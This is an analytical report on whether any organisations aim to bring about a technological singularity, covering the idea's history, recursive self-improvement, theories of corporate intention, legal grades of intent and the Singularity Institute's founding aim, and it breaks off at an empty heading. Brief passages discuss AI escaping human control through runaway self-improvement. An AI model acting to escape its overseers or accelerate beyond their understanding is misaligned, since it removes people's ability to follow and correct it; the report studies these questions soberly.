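# Do any organisations aim to bring about a technological singularity? Stated aims, real aims and side effects

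## What it would mean to aim at a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or follow. In most accounts, AI smarter than people drives the change. Mathematicians, science fiction writers and futurists have argued for decades about whether it will happen. A newer question is whether any organisation is trying to bring it about.

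A few organisations have named the singularity as their goal, and several now say that they are building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field) or AI that improves itself. It is harder to show that other organisations aim at a singularity. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes human-level AI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations within the next decade. But a company can want human-level AI without wanting a singularity, and the firms that sell it chips and electricity may have no view on the matter.

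### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. Later writers have often printed it as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was summarising the conversation and did not put the sentence in quotation marks.

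The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that human survival depends on building one early, which is close to a recommendation.

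Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of minds greater than human ones, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had still been imagining ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human minds essential to a singularity, since without them there would only be a glut of technical riches. Such minds might arise in a single computer, in a large network, through very close links between people and computers, or through biology. Vinge expected them to arise by one of these routes between 2005 and 2030.

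The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its widest audience and changed its emphasis. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period of change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life, with people merging with their technology. Growth rates would stay finite, but to a person without enhancements they would look like a break in history. Kurzweil dated this period to about 2045. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces that date largely to a projection of computer hardware, plus a guess at how much computation would disrupt society.

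### Three senses of the word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several ideas. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools in a post on the institute's blog.

- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions.
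- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because to know what a cleverer mind will do you would have to be as clever yourself.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. In its strong form each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

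Yudkowsky observed that the strong versions conflict, although the mild ones support one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to the year 2099 is making a prediction that would be impossible under the strong horizon view, and is assuming a steady pace that a real explosion would disrupt. Two organisations could therefore both declare support for "the singularity" and disagree about nearly everything that is supposed to happen.

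In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took the intelligence explosion as the core meaning and also described a stricter, mathematical one. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are machines running on the new computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepted that physical limits rule this out in practice, and Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "Singularity" for any very rapid AI take-off, whether or not it involves a true mathematical singularity.

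Whether anyone can aim at a singularity depends on what the word means. If it means an intelligence explosion, a single laboratory could try to start one by hiring researchers, buying computing power and having its best AI design a better one. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on that possibility. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, in *"Millions of Digital Researchers"*, they warned that a single organisation might come to run the equivalent of millions of first-rate human researchers.

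How much one laboratory could do alone depends on what AI would have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better AI software from one that also needs AI to improve chip designs, and from a "full-stack" one that needs AI to improve chip production too. A well-funded laboratory could attempt the software version by itself, but for the full-stack version it would need chip factories, which usually belong to someone else.

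Accelerating change is much less suitable as a goal, because it is the sum of what a whole economy does. A science ministry could double its budget in the hope of speeding up change, but it would add only a little to a trend it does not control.

A prediction horizon is an even stranger goal, since it describes what observers can know. Parents cannot predict what a newborn will be doing at forty, but hardly anyone has a child for the sake of that uncertainty. Similarly, a laboratory might want to create a mind greater than any human one and accept that nobody can predict what would follow. If it said it was working towards the singularity in Vinge's sense, the natural interpretation would be that it wanted to create such a mind, rather than to make the future unpredictable.

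An organisation can have "singularity" in its name and use the word in a weaker sense. David Wood points out in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that Singularity University, which has run courses since 2008, uses it for the disruption that occurs when something like digital photography overtakes film.

### From AGI to the singularity

Most AI companies describe their work in terms of stages that would come before a singularity, and these stages are loosely defined.

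Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, though organisations differ on exactly what qualifies. Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Chalmers suggested a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a demanding standard but a lower one than Chalmers's.

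Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still, with little human help. Writers also disagree about what counts as RSI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out, while other authors require full automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres would qualify, even without one program rewriting its own code, provided that each round of improvement made the next easier. AI that merely helps with research does not meet that condition.

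People who expect a singularity often link these terms in a chain. AGI makes it possible to automate AI research, automated research becomes RSI, RSI produces superintelligence, and superintelligence brings the singularity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the later part of the chain, with the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and RSI as the mechanism.

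The order of the early steps is uncertain. An AI might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at much else, so automated research could arrive before AGI. It could also arrive well after AGI if companies are slow to change or regulators insist on human staff. Superintelligence could also be reached without RSI. Genewein and colleagues list four routes to it from AGI: more computing power and larger systems, a new kind of AI design, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They expect that several could happen at once.

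The most contested step is the one from automated research to a process that keeps accelerating. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Higher efficiency has two effects on the rate of further improvement, written *Ȧ*. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it raises the AI's capabilities, *C*, which help with the search. The model measures each effect as an elasticity, *ε*, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. If computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed, progress speeds up by itself only when

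$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the difficulty of finding ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below one, because the easy discoveries come first. The second term, the AI loop, is the effect of capabilities on research multiplied by the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. To use invented numbers, if the first term is 0.4 and the two parts of the loop are 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth slows down however much of the work AI is doing. If the effect of capabilities on research rises from 0.8 to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1, which is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

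Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of where things stood in September 2026. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, they calculated that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure had been about 9%. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and they found the return increasing, so the result describes only that point in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise ties the change to a stability threshold and not to any particular level of intelligence. A laboratory could therefore, in principle, build AGI and stay below the threshold.

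Sceptics doubt that the acceleration would last long enough even if it began. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the researcher François Chollet among those who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent a rapid escape from human control. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the sceptical case at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If intelligence grew at 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a well-known model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes under 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims of such fast growth need strong evidence, and that the record of other fields is discouraging. A famous 1960 model of world population, extrapolated in a similar way, gave an infinite population by 2026. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor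 of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on them.

These are good reasons to be cautious about long extrapolations, but they are weaker as evidence about AI. In Thorstad's examples, people did the research, and a better chip or crop did not become a better researcher. The second term of the formula represents the effect of AI improving as a researcher, and nobody yet knows how large that effect will get.

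The size of the final step, from superintelligence to singularity, depends partly on how singularity is defined. Vinge's definition requires little beyond superintelligence, but Kurzweil's requires the change to reach the whole of human life, which could take much longer. Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, noted in August 2026 that even if there were a rapid explosion inside the laboratories, its wider effects would have to wait for companies to reorganise their work and for governments to acquire expertise.

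An organisation can aim at an early link without aiming at the last one. Imagine a drug company that trains an AI to write and test machine-learning code because engineers are expensive. It is trying to automate AI research, but it may expect to save a third of its budget and then see the gains level off, and its directors may not know of Good's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research, as Booth reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). That places them at the second link but doesn't show how much further they mean to go.

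Someone also has to choose to continue past AGI. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence holds unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create more intelligent ones. A disaster, a lack of desire to go on, or a deliberate ban could do that. A laboratory could accept every technical step in the argument and still intend to stop at AGI. It could also go further than it intended. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

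### Forecasts, descriptions and aims

Much of the confusion about who wants a singularity comes from failing to distinguish forecasts, descriptions and aims. Suppose the director of an imaginary laboratory called Larkfield tells a conference that machines will outthink people by 2035. That is a forecast, and a campaigner who wants to shut Larkfield down could make the same one. The next year, the director says that AI now does most of Larkfield's research and that the singularity has begun. That is a description, and it would be equally true or false if a rival had said it. The director states an aim only when saying that Larkfield exists to build an AI that will design its own successors, and to carry on until no human can follow them.

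Real texts mix the three. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine and urged people to build one soon. Vinge argued that if the singularity was possible, competition made it unstoppable, but added that "we are the initiators" and could still influence how it began. The 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, which Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, was a warning, yet its signatories included a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. A person can fear an outcome, predict it and still work on something that might cause it. Company leaders' remarks that the singularity has already started are, on their face, descriptions.

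The hardest sentences to interpret are those in which "we" could mean either humanity or the organisation. Larkfield's director might say, "We will reach the singularity by 2035." This is a forecast if "we" means humanity and a plan if it means Larkfield. One way to tell is to ask what the director would do if progress fell behind. A forecaster would change the date, while someone with a plan would want more researchers and chips.

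## How to tell what an organisation intends

People can ask Larkfield's director about their beliefs and wishes, but the company consists of a board, funds and perhaps four hundred employees who disagree about most things. Anyone who says that the company aims at a singularity needs to explain how a company can aim at anything, and needs a way to distinguish the results it seeks from those it merely expects.

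### Whether a company can have aims

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have intentions of its own. He observed that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: an organisational chart that shows who may decide what, and a set of rules that determines when their decisions count as the company's. If three directors agree over lunch to buy a data centre, the plan is theirs alone, but it becomes the company's too when they vote for it at a properly called meeting, in line with the company's established policy. The company's reason for buying may differ from the directors' reasons, since one of them may have voted yes to please a friend.

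Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that voting can leave a group with a view that none of its members holds. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells one of Pettit's examples, in which three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a workplace safety measure. Each will vote yes only if they think the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

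| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is inconsistent. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for giving up the pay, yet none of the three employees wants to give it up. They reject the proposal if they vote on it as a whole, but approve it if they vote on each condition separately and accept the conclusion that follows.

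A group can also reject a conclusion that most of its members accept. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial involved either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial. But a majority rejects each ground, so a court that votes on each ground separately will refuse the retrial.

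List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. No voting rule for logically connected questions can guarantee that a group's answers will be complete and consistent if the rule accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats all the questions alike. Pettit thinks that groups with lasting purposes tend to stand by their earlier reasoning, and so sometimes reach conclusions their members dislike. Larkfield's board might have resolved years ago to automate any job that its AI does more cheaply than people. Once the AI becomes good at designing models, that policy implies that it should design the next one, even if every director now feels uneasy.

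Sceptics reply that only people have intentions, and that "Larkfield intends" is shorthand for what some people at Larkfield intend. The philosopher John Danley argued against French that a formal decision structure shows how a company is supposed to decide, but people inside companies often decide in other ways. The voting examples are also weak because they assume that members vote sincerely. An employee who opposes the pay sacrifice and can see that the votes will lead to it has a reason to say that the danger is slight. If members do this, the group's view matches theirs again.

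*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looked for gaps in practice between a group's attitudes and those of its members. It compared the force, as precedent, of reasons that a majority of a court's members supported with that of stated premises that only a minority supported. It found no such gap. Courts are not much like companies, where orders often come from the top and votes are rarer, but the finding suggests that these gaps are less common in practice than is logically possible.

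The two sides can still investigate Larkfield in the same way, by reading its minutes and its budget. A believer in group agency will say that Larkfield has an aim when it has settled on that aim through its procedures and its staff act on it. A sceptic will say that Larkfield's aim is whatever the people who control its money and staff have settled on. They differ mainly when the people change. If every founder leaves and the money still goes to the same project, the believer can say that the aim survived, while the sceptic has to find out what the new people want. On both views, a founder's private dream of a singularity is not an aim of the company, and neither is a hope shared by most employees.

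### Official goals and operative goals

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow divided the goals of organisations into official and operative ones. Official goals are the general purposes an organisation gives in its charter, annual reports or public statements. Operative goals are the ends its working policies serve, whatever its charter says. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Perrow complained that most studies of complex organisations took official goals at face value, if they mentioned goals at all. Similarly, in this report a stated aim is a goal that an organisation declares in its own words, and an operative aim is one that its decisions, budgets and plans serve, declared or not.

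Official goals are usually vague because they have to please a lot of people. Kerr (1975), in an article on badly designed reward systems, gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care", which hardly anyone objects to but which settles nothing. An operative goal specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will get lower priority, so it is more informative and less popular. A laboratory that promises AI for the benefit of everyone tells an outsider very little, since no laboratory promises the opposite. It would reveal more by setting a date for AI to run its research department and closing a profitable product to pay for it, because it could miss the date and some shareholders would resent the decision.

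An outsider can find an organisation's official goals in its published documents. Operative goals are harder to find because organisations rarely publish them as such. Perrow looked for them by asking which task was most pressing at an organisation's stage of growth: raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skilled people or coordinating the work. The people who perform that task gain power, and their interests limit which goals the organisation can pursue. Perrow's main example was the voluntary general hospital. Trustees, doctors or administrators might dominate it at different times, and each group would steer it differently even though its charter stayed the same.

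One way to judge what Larkfield intends is to ask whom it would find hardest to replace. If it depends on investors to pay for computing power, its real aims will probably lean towards what those investors want. If it depends on a dozen researchers who would leave unless they could work on self-improving AI, the researchers will have more say in its aims.

Choices between goals are more direct evidence. When two projects need the same chips, someone decides which one waits, and a series of such decisions shows an order of priority that a mission statement can leave out. But conduct can also mislead. Kerr's main subject was organisations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. An observer who looked only at promotions might conclude that a university did not care about teaching. That might be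 true, or the committee might have counted what was easy to count. A budget is also good evidence of an organisation's aims, but it can be the result of habit or a bad incentive scheme.

### Intending and foreseeing

Suppose that Larkfield's budget does serve automated AI research, and that its directors expect this to speed up AI until nobody can follow it. They may still not want that to happen. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down their shoes but doesn't intend to wear them down.

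Philosophers have studied the distinction between intending and foreseeing a result mainly because of the doctrine of double effect, which has roots in medieval Catholic thought. The doctrine says that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible even when aiming at the same harm, as an end or as a means, would be wrong. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists the usual conditions: a justified end, justified means, no intention to cause the bad result, and enough good to make up for it. McMahan (2009) reports that the consensus behind this view of permissibility had dissolved over the previous four decades. That dispute is about morality, and someone who rejects the doctrine still needs the distinction to describe what a company is trying to do.

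*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* distinguishes intended effects, which a person seeks as an end or as a means, from foreseen side effects, which the person expects and causes but does not seek. A company therefore intends its means as well as its ends. If Larkfield's directors care only about curing disease but plan to find the cures by building a superintelligence, they intend to build a superintelligence.

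Michael Bratman also described how people act when they intend a result. They work out how to get it, rule out plans that would prevent it, and watch for signs that their efforts are failing and correct them.

Two imaginary wartime pilots illustrate this. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to break the enemy's morale. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. Terror Bomber also has to reject any troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, because it would wreck the plan, whereas Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would follow them, but Strategic Bomber would still fly to the factory.

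A company's files can contain the same three signs. Suppose Larkfield says it is automating AI research only to save on salaries, and that a runaway acceleration would be an unwelcome by-product. If this is true, its planning papers should deal with wages and reliability, and contain little about shortening the time between one AI-designed model and the next. It should be willing to license a rival's research software if that saves more money, even though this would end its own chain of self-designed models. And if the AI stops speeding up but still does the work cheaply, Larkfield should be content. If it instead hires forty researchers to restart the acceleration, it wanted the acceleration.

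Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, warns that the example of the two pilots does not specify whether their circumstances are otherwise identical or what else they have in mind, so a reader may be reacting to those unstated differences. This criticism concerns the moral use of the example more than Bratman's three signs, but it also applies to comparisons between companies, because two laboratories always differ in more than their intentions.

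A harder problem is that a means and a side effect can be too closely connected to separate. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the subject of *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. Jonathan Bennett noticed that Terror Bomber's plan strictly requires only that the enemy believe the children are dead until the war ends, so the pilot could say that their actual deaths were not part of his plan. Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped behind a large man stuck in the mouth of a cave. If they used dynamite to get out, they could hardly say that they had intended only to blow him to pieces and had merely foreseen his death.

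A laboratory could make the same argument, saying that it intends AI to do all its research and that the resulting acceleration is a side effect. One way to test this claim is to ask whether the plan could succeed without the supposed side effect, and whether the planners would then be satisfied. A man cannot survive being in pieces, so the cavers' distinction is only verbal. But a fully automated laboratory could make slow progress, as the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model allows. If Larkfield's directors would be satisfied with slow progress, they do not intend the acceleration. If they would consider it a failure, they do intend it, although they may still regret that people can no longer follow the research. This test does not settle the case of Bennett's pilot, whose plan would have worked even if his victims had been dead only temporarily, and some cases will remain borderline.

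### How the law grades intention

Legal systems have drawn the lines more firmly because courts have to decide borderline cases. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines four mental states. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. People act purposely when the result is their "conscious object", a phrase that also appears in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*. They act knowingly when they are practically certain that the result will follow. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence means failing to notice such a risk when one should have.

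A builder who blows up a wall to kill the person behind it acts with purpose. A builder who only wants the wall gone but knows that someone is behind it acts with knowledge. One who suspects that someone may be there and doesn't check is reckless, and one who never considers the possibility, even though children play there every day, is negligent.

English law distinguishes less sharply between purpose and knowledge. *R v Woollin* (1998) concerned a man who lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted the child to die. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer intention if Woollin had realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. According to Legum's case brief, Lord Steyn held that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. On appeal, the House of Lords replaced the murder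 conviction with one for manslaughter. A jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury that was not his aim only if it was virtually certain and he knew it.

Even then, foresight is not quite the same as intention. The London solicitors' association LCCSA summarises a later appeal concerning youths who threw a man off a bridge after he had said that he could not swim. The court held that the law did not yet define intent as awareness that a result is virtually certain, though such awareness is strong evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

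How certain a person was that a result would follow matters only if they were not aiming at it. Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a set of model answers for law students, discusses a man who tries to kill a woman by a method he thinks is unlikely to work, and succeeds. He intended to kill her, even though he thought he would probably fail.

A laboratory can intend to bring about a singularity even if it puts its chances of success at one in twenty. A laboratory that does not want a singularity will hardly ever meet the *Woollin* standard, because nobody can be virtually certain that one will result from a particular company's work. If such a laboratory is worried, it is usually aware only of a risk. Under the American code's definitions, that is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, and it counts as recklessness only if the risk is substantial and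 the laboratory has no good justification for taking it.

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it the intentions of people who work there. English courts have traditionally looked for a "directing mind", somebody senior enough to stand for the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior for his failings to count as Tesco's. A 2023 statute extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes. The American federal rule is broader. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, federal courts have attributed to companies the acts and intentions of employees doing their jobs, at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1987 an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank had known. Australian federal law lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated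 the offence, which is close to Perrow's idea of an operative goal.

If a team leader at Larkfield were secretly trying to start an intelligence explosion, the company might at once count as intending it under the American approach, but not under the older English one. The English approach seems better for finding out what a company aims at, as opposed to deciding whom to punish. The team leader's project becomes evidence of Larkfield's aim once the people who control the budget know about it and keep funding it.

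Adding up employees' knowledge is also a poor guide to what a company foresees. One engineer may know that a customer is buying an unusual number of chips, and another may know that this customer is working on self-improving AI. Nobody at the company foresees that the chips could be used for that work until someone connects the two facts.

### How dread affects judgements of intention

People who apply these distinctions usually have feelings about the outcome, and those feelings can change their verdict. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) by giving each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman replies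 that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted effect.

Most people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar split among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill without caring what happened to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when the order took them out of it. Across the two experiments, people gave the uncaring agents an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6.

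Larger studies have confirmed the result. FORRT's atlas of replications, on its page for *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successful replications from 2018. The larger one had almost 8,000 participants, and the effect was somewhat stronger than in the original park study. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. There, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The asymmetry was stronger among people in managerial jobs.

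The Knobe effect may not be universal. The Persian-language study *Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect* tested sixteen stories on 416 Iranian students and did not find the effect in any of them. Only 26 students read each story, but an effect as large as the German one should usually show up in groups that small. In Germany, the gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background. Culture may therefore affect how strongly people respond to such stories.

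The effect extends to companies. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with an invented firm, ACME Inc. When the firm's programme harmed the environment, 87% of participants judged the harm intentional, and when it helped, 44% judged the help intentional. In another version, every board member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board adopted it in the interests of the company and its shareholders. 76% still said the board had harmed the environment intentionally, and List and Pettit's theory allows a group to have an intention that its members all opposed. These results show how people talk about groups, but people could be wrong about what groups are.

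Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe suggests that people are readier to blame than to praise, and that this affects which actions they judge to be intentional. A rival account is that people don't really think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and say he did only because a "no" would seem to excuse him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood appeared to confirm this in 2021, when they found that participants tended to agree with a statement that denied intention but blamed the chairman for knowingly doing harm.

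In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler doubted that people had accepted every part of that long sentence. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that covered every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman had acted intentionally and deserved blame, while 21% ranked first the statement that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally. Both statements condemn the chairman, so a wish to condemn him cannot explain why more people chose the one that said he acted intentionally. Other researchers think that people infer something further about the chairman's attitudes, or that moral disapproval distorts their judgement. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say that their data rule out none of the theories, but they doubt that any single explanation covers everyone, since the strength of the effect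 varies between groups.

No participants in these studies were asked about a singularity, but the situation is similar. Many people regard a singularity as a possible catastrophe, and others look forward to it. One person from each group could read the same minutes from Larkfield, agree about every fact, and still disagree about whether the company intends to cause a singularity. The person who dreads it will probably be more inclined to say yes. A partial remedy is to imagine the same documents with a different result, such as much cheaper electricity, and see whether they still seem to show that the company intends it.

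It also helps to ask whether an outcome was one of the organisation's aims, which is a narrower question than whether the organisation brought it about intentionally. Bratman held that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it, as when they knowingly accept a side effect. If that is right, Knobe's participants may be correct that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but it would not follow that harming it was one of his aims.

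### A five-step scale

These distinctions can be arranged on a scale, running from the closest connection with a singularity to the most distant.

| Step | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the singularity as an aim | A charter, founding text or board-approved mission that commits the organisation to bringing one about | The text is a forecast or a description, gives only a founder's private view, or uses "singularity" for ordinary disruption |
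| 2. Names superintelligence or recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an aim | An official statement that the organisation is trying to build superintelligence or AI that improves itself | The statement concerns only human-level AI, AI that assists researchers, or what other people will build |
| 3. Pursues automated AI research as a means | Money, staff, chips and deadlines for AI that does AI research, together with Bratman's signs of intention | The organisation only uses ordinary coding tools, or its plans leave the research itself to people |
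| 4. Foresees contributing but aims elsewhere | Records that decision-makers expected their work to help bring a singularity about, with no sign that they steered towards one | Decision-makers had no such expectation, or they changed their plans to make a singularity likelier |
| 5. Contributes without foreseeing it | A real contribution to other people's progress, and records showing that decision-makers did not expect this result | A memo, warning or risk assessment that reached decision-makers and led them to expect it |

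Steps 1 and 2 concern stated aims and step 3 concerns an operative aim, so an organisation can be at one step by its words and another by its conduct. A society whose charter commits it to the singularity is at step 1 by its words, but if it spends all its money on social events, its spending is little evidence that it pursues that goal. A company at step 3 has adopted a means that could lead to a singularity, but it may not want one, and showing that it does requires separate evidence.

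Step 4 covers everything from near certainty to faint suspicion, so it helps to record how likely the decision-makers thought the result was. The last step is the hardest to prove because it requires showing that the decision-makers did not expect the result. A single memo can refute it, and that memo may exist but be unpublished. Results of this kind are unforeseen effects or, in the sociologist Robert Merton's older phrase, unanticipated consequences.

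In its charter, Larkfield, a hypothetical company, promises AI that benefits humanity. Its director said in a speech that the company exists to build an AI that will design its own successors until no human can follow them. The board never adopted that statement, but it reserved 60% of Larkfield's computing power for an AI meant to design the company's next model by 2029. It also refused a cheaper licence for a rival's research software because the licence would have ended that project, and it paid for forty more researchers when progress slowed. The board has also resolved to pause if staff can no longer explain how a new model works.

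The charter does not place Larkfield at step 1 or step 2. The speech would do so if the board had approved it, but for now it shows only what the director wants. Step 3 is well supported, since the company planned automated research, turned down an option that conflicted with those plans and worked harder when they faltered. The resolution to pause is only weak evidence against a wish to carry on to a singularity, because Larkfield has not yet had to give anything up to keep it. If the time to pause comes and the board repeals the resolution so that the work can continue, the case for a more ambitious aim will be much stronger.

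Hallam Semiconductor, an invented chip maker, sells processors to Larkfield, to car manufacturers and to weather services. In its annual report, the company promises good products and steady returns. The board read in a strategy paper that AI laboratories would soon buy half the company's output, that several of them were trying to automate AI research, and that this would probably lead to machines that nobody understood. The board accepted the analysis and voted to build another factory.

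The strategy paper rules out step 5, but it does not show that Hallam wants a singularity, and the rest of the record suggests that Hallam doesn't. Hallam would be just as pleased if Larkfield gave up AI research and used the same number of chips to forecast the weather, which places Hallam at step 4. The verdict would change if Hallam began selling chips at a loss to whichever laboratory was closest to RSI, with no prospect of earning the money back. It might also change if the new factory could pay for itself only through the demand created by a runaway acceleration, because Hallam's business plan would then depend on the acceleration and Hallam would have reason to help it along.

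If only a junior analyst had read the strategy paper, Hallam would be at step 5, even though one of its employees had foreseen what would happen.

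## Organisations that named the singularity as their purpose

Very few organisations have met the test for step 1, a founding text or approved mission that commits them to bringing about a singularity. The clearest case is a small American charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has reversed its original aim, campaigning for governments to stop anyone from bringing about a singularity.

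### The Singularity Institute's founding aim

In April 2001 the Institute gained tax-exempt status. Yudkowsky's announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". The Institute planned to design, develop and teach a "seed AI" that would become the first AI to surpass people. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted the Institute's description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

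That description defined the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology, whether by brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, or AI. The Institute thus combined Good's intelligence explosion with Vinge's horizon, and had an aim that a team of programmers could at least attempt.

The Institute's early tax returns worded its purpose differently, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent towards people. On this wording alone, the Institute belongs at step 2, whereas the announcement puts it at step 1. The difference is small, because the Institute used "the Singularity" to mean an AI that improved itself beyond human ability.

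### A plan for a seed AI

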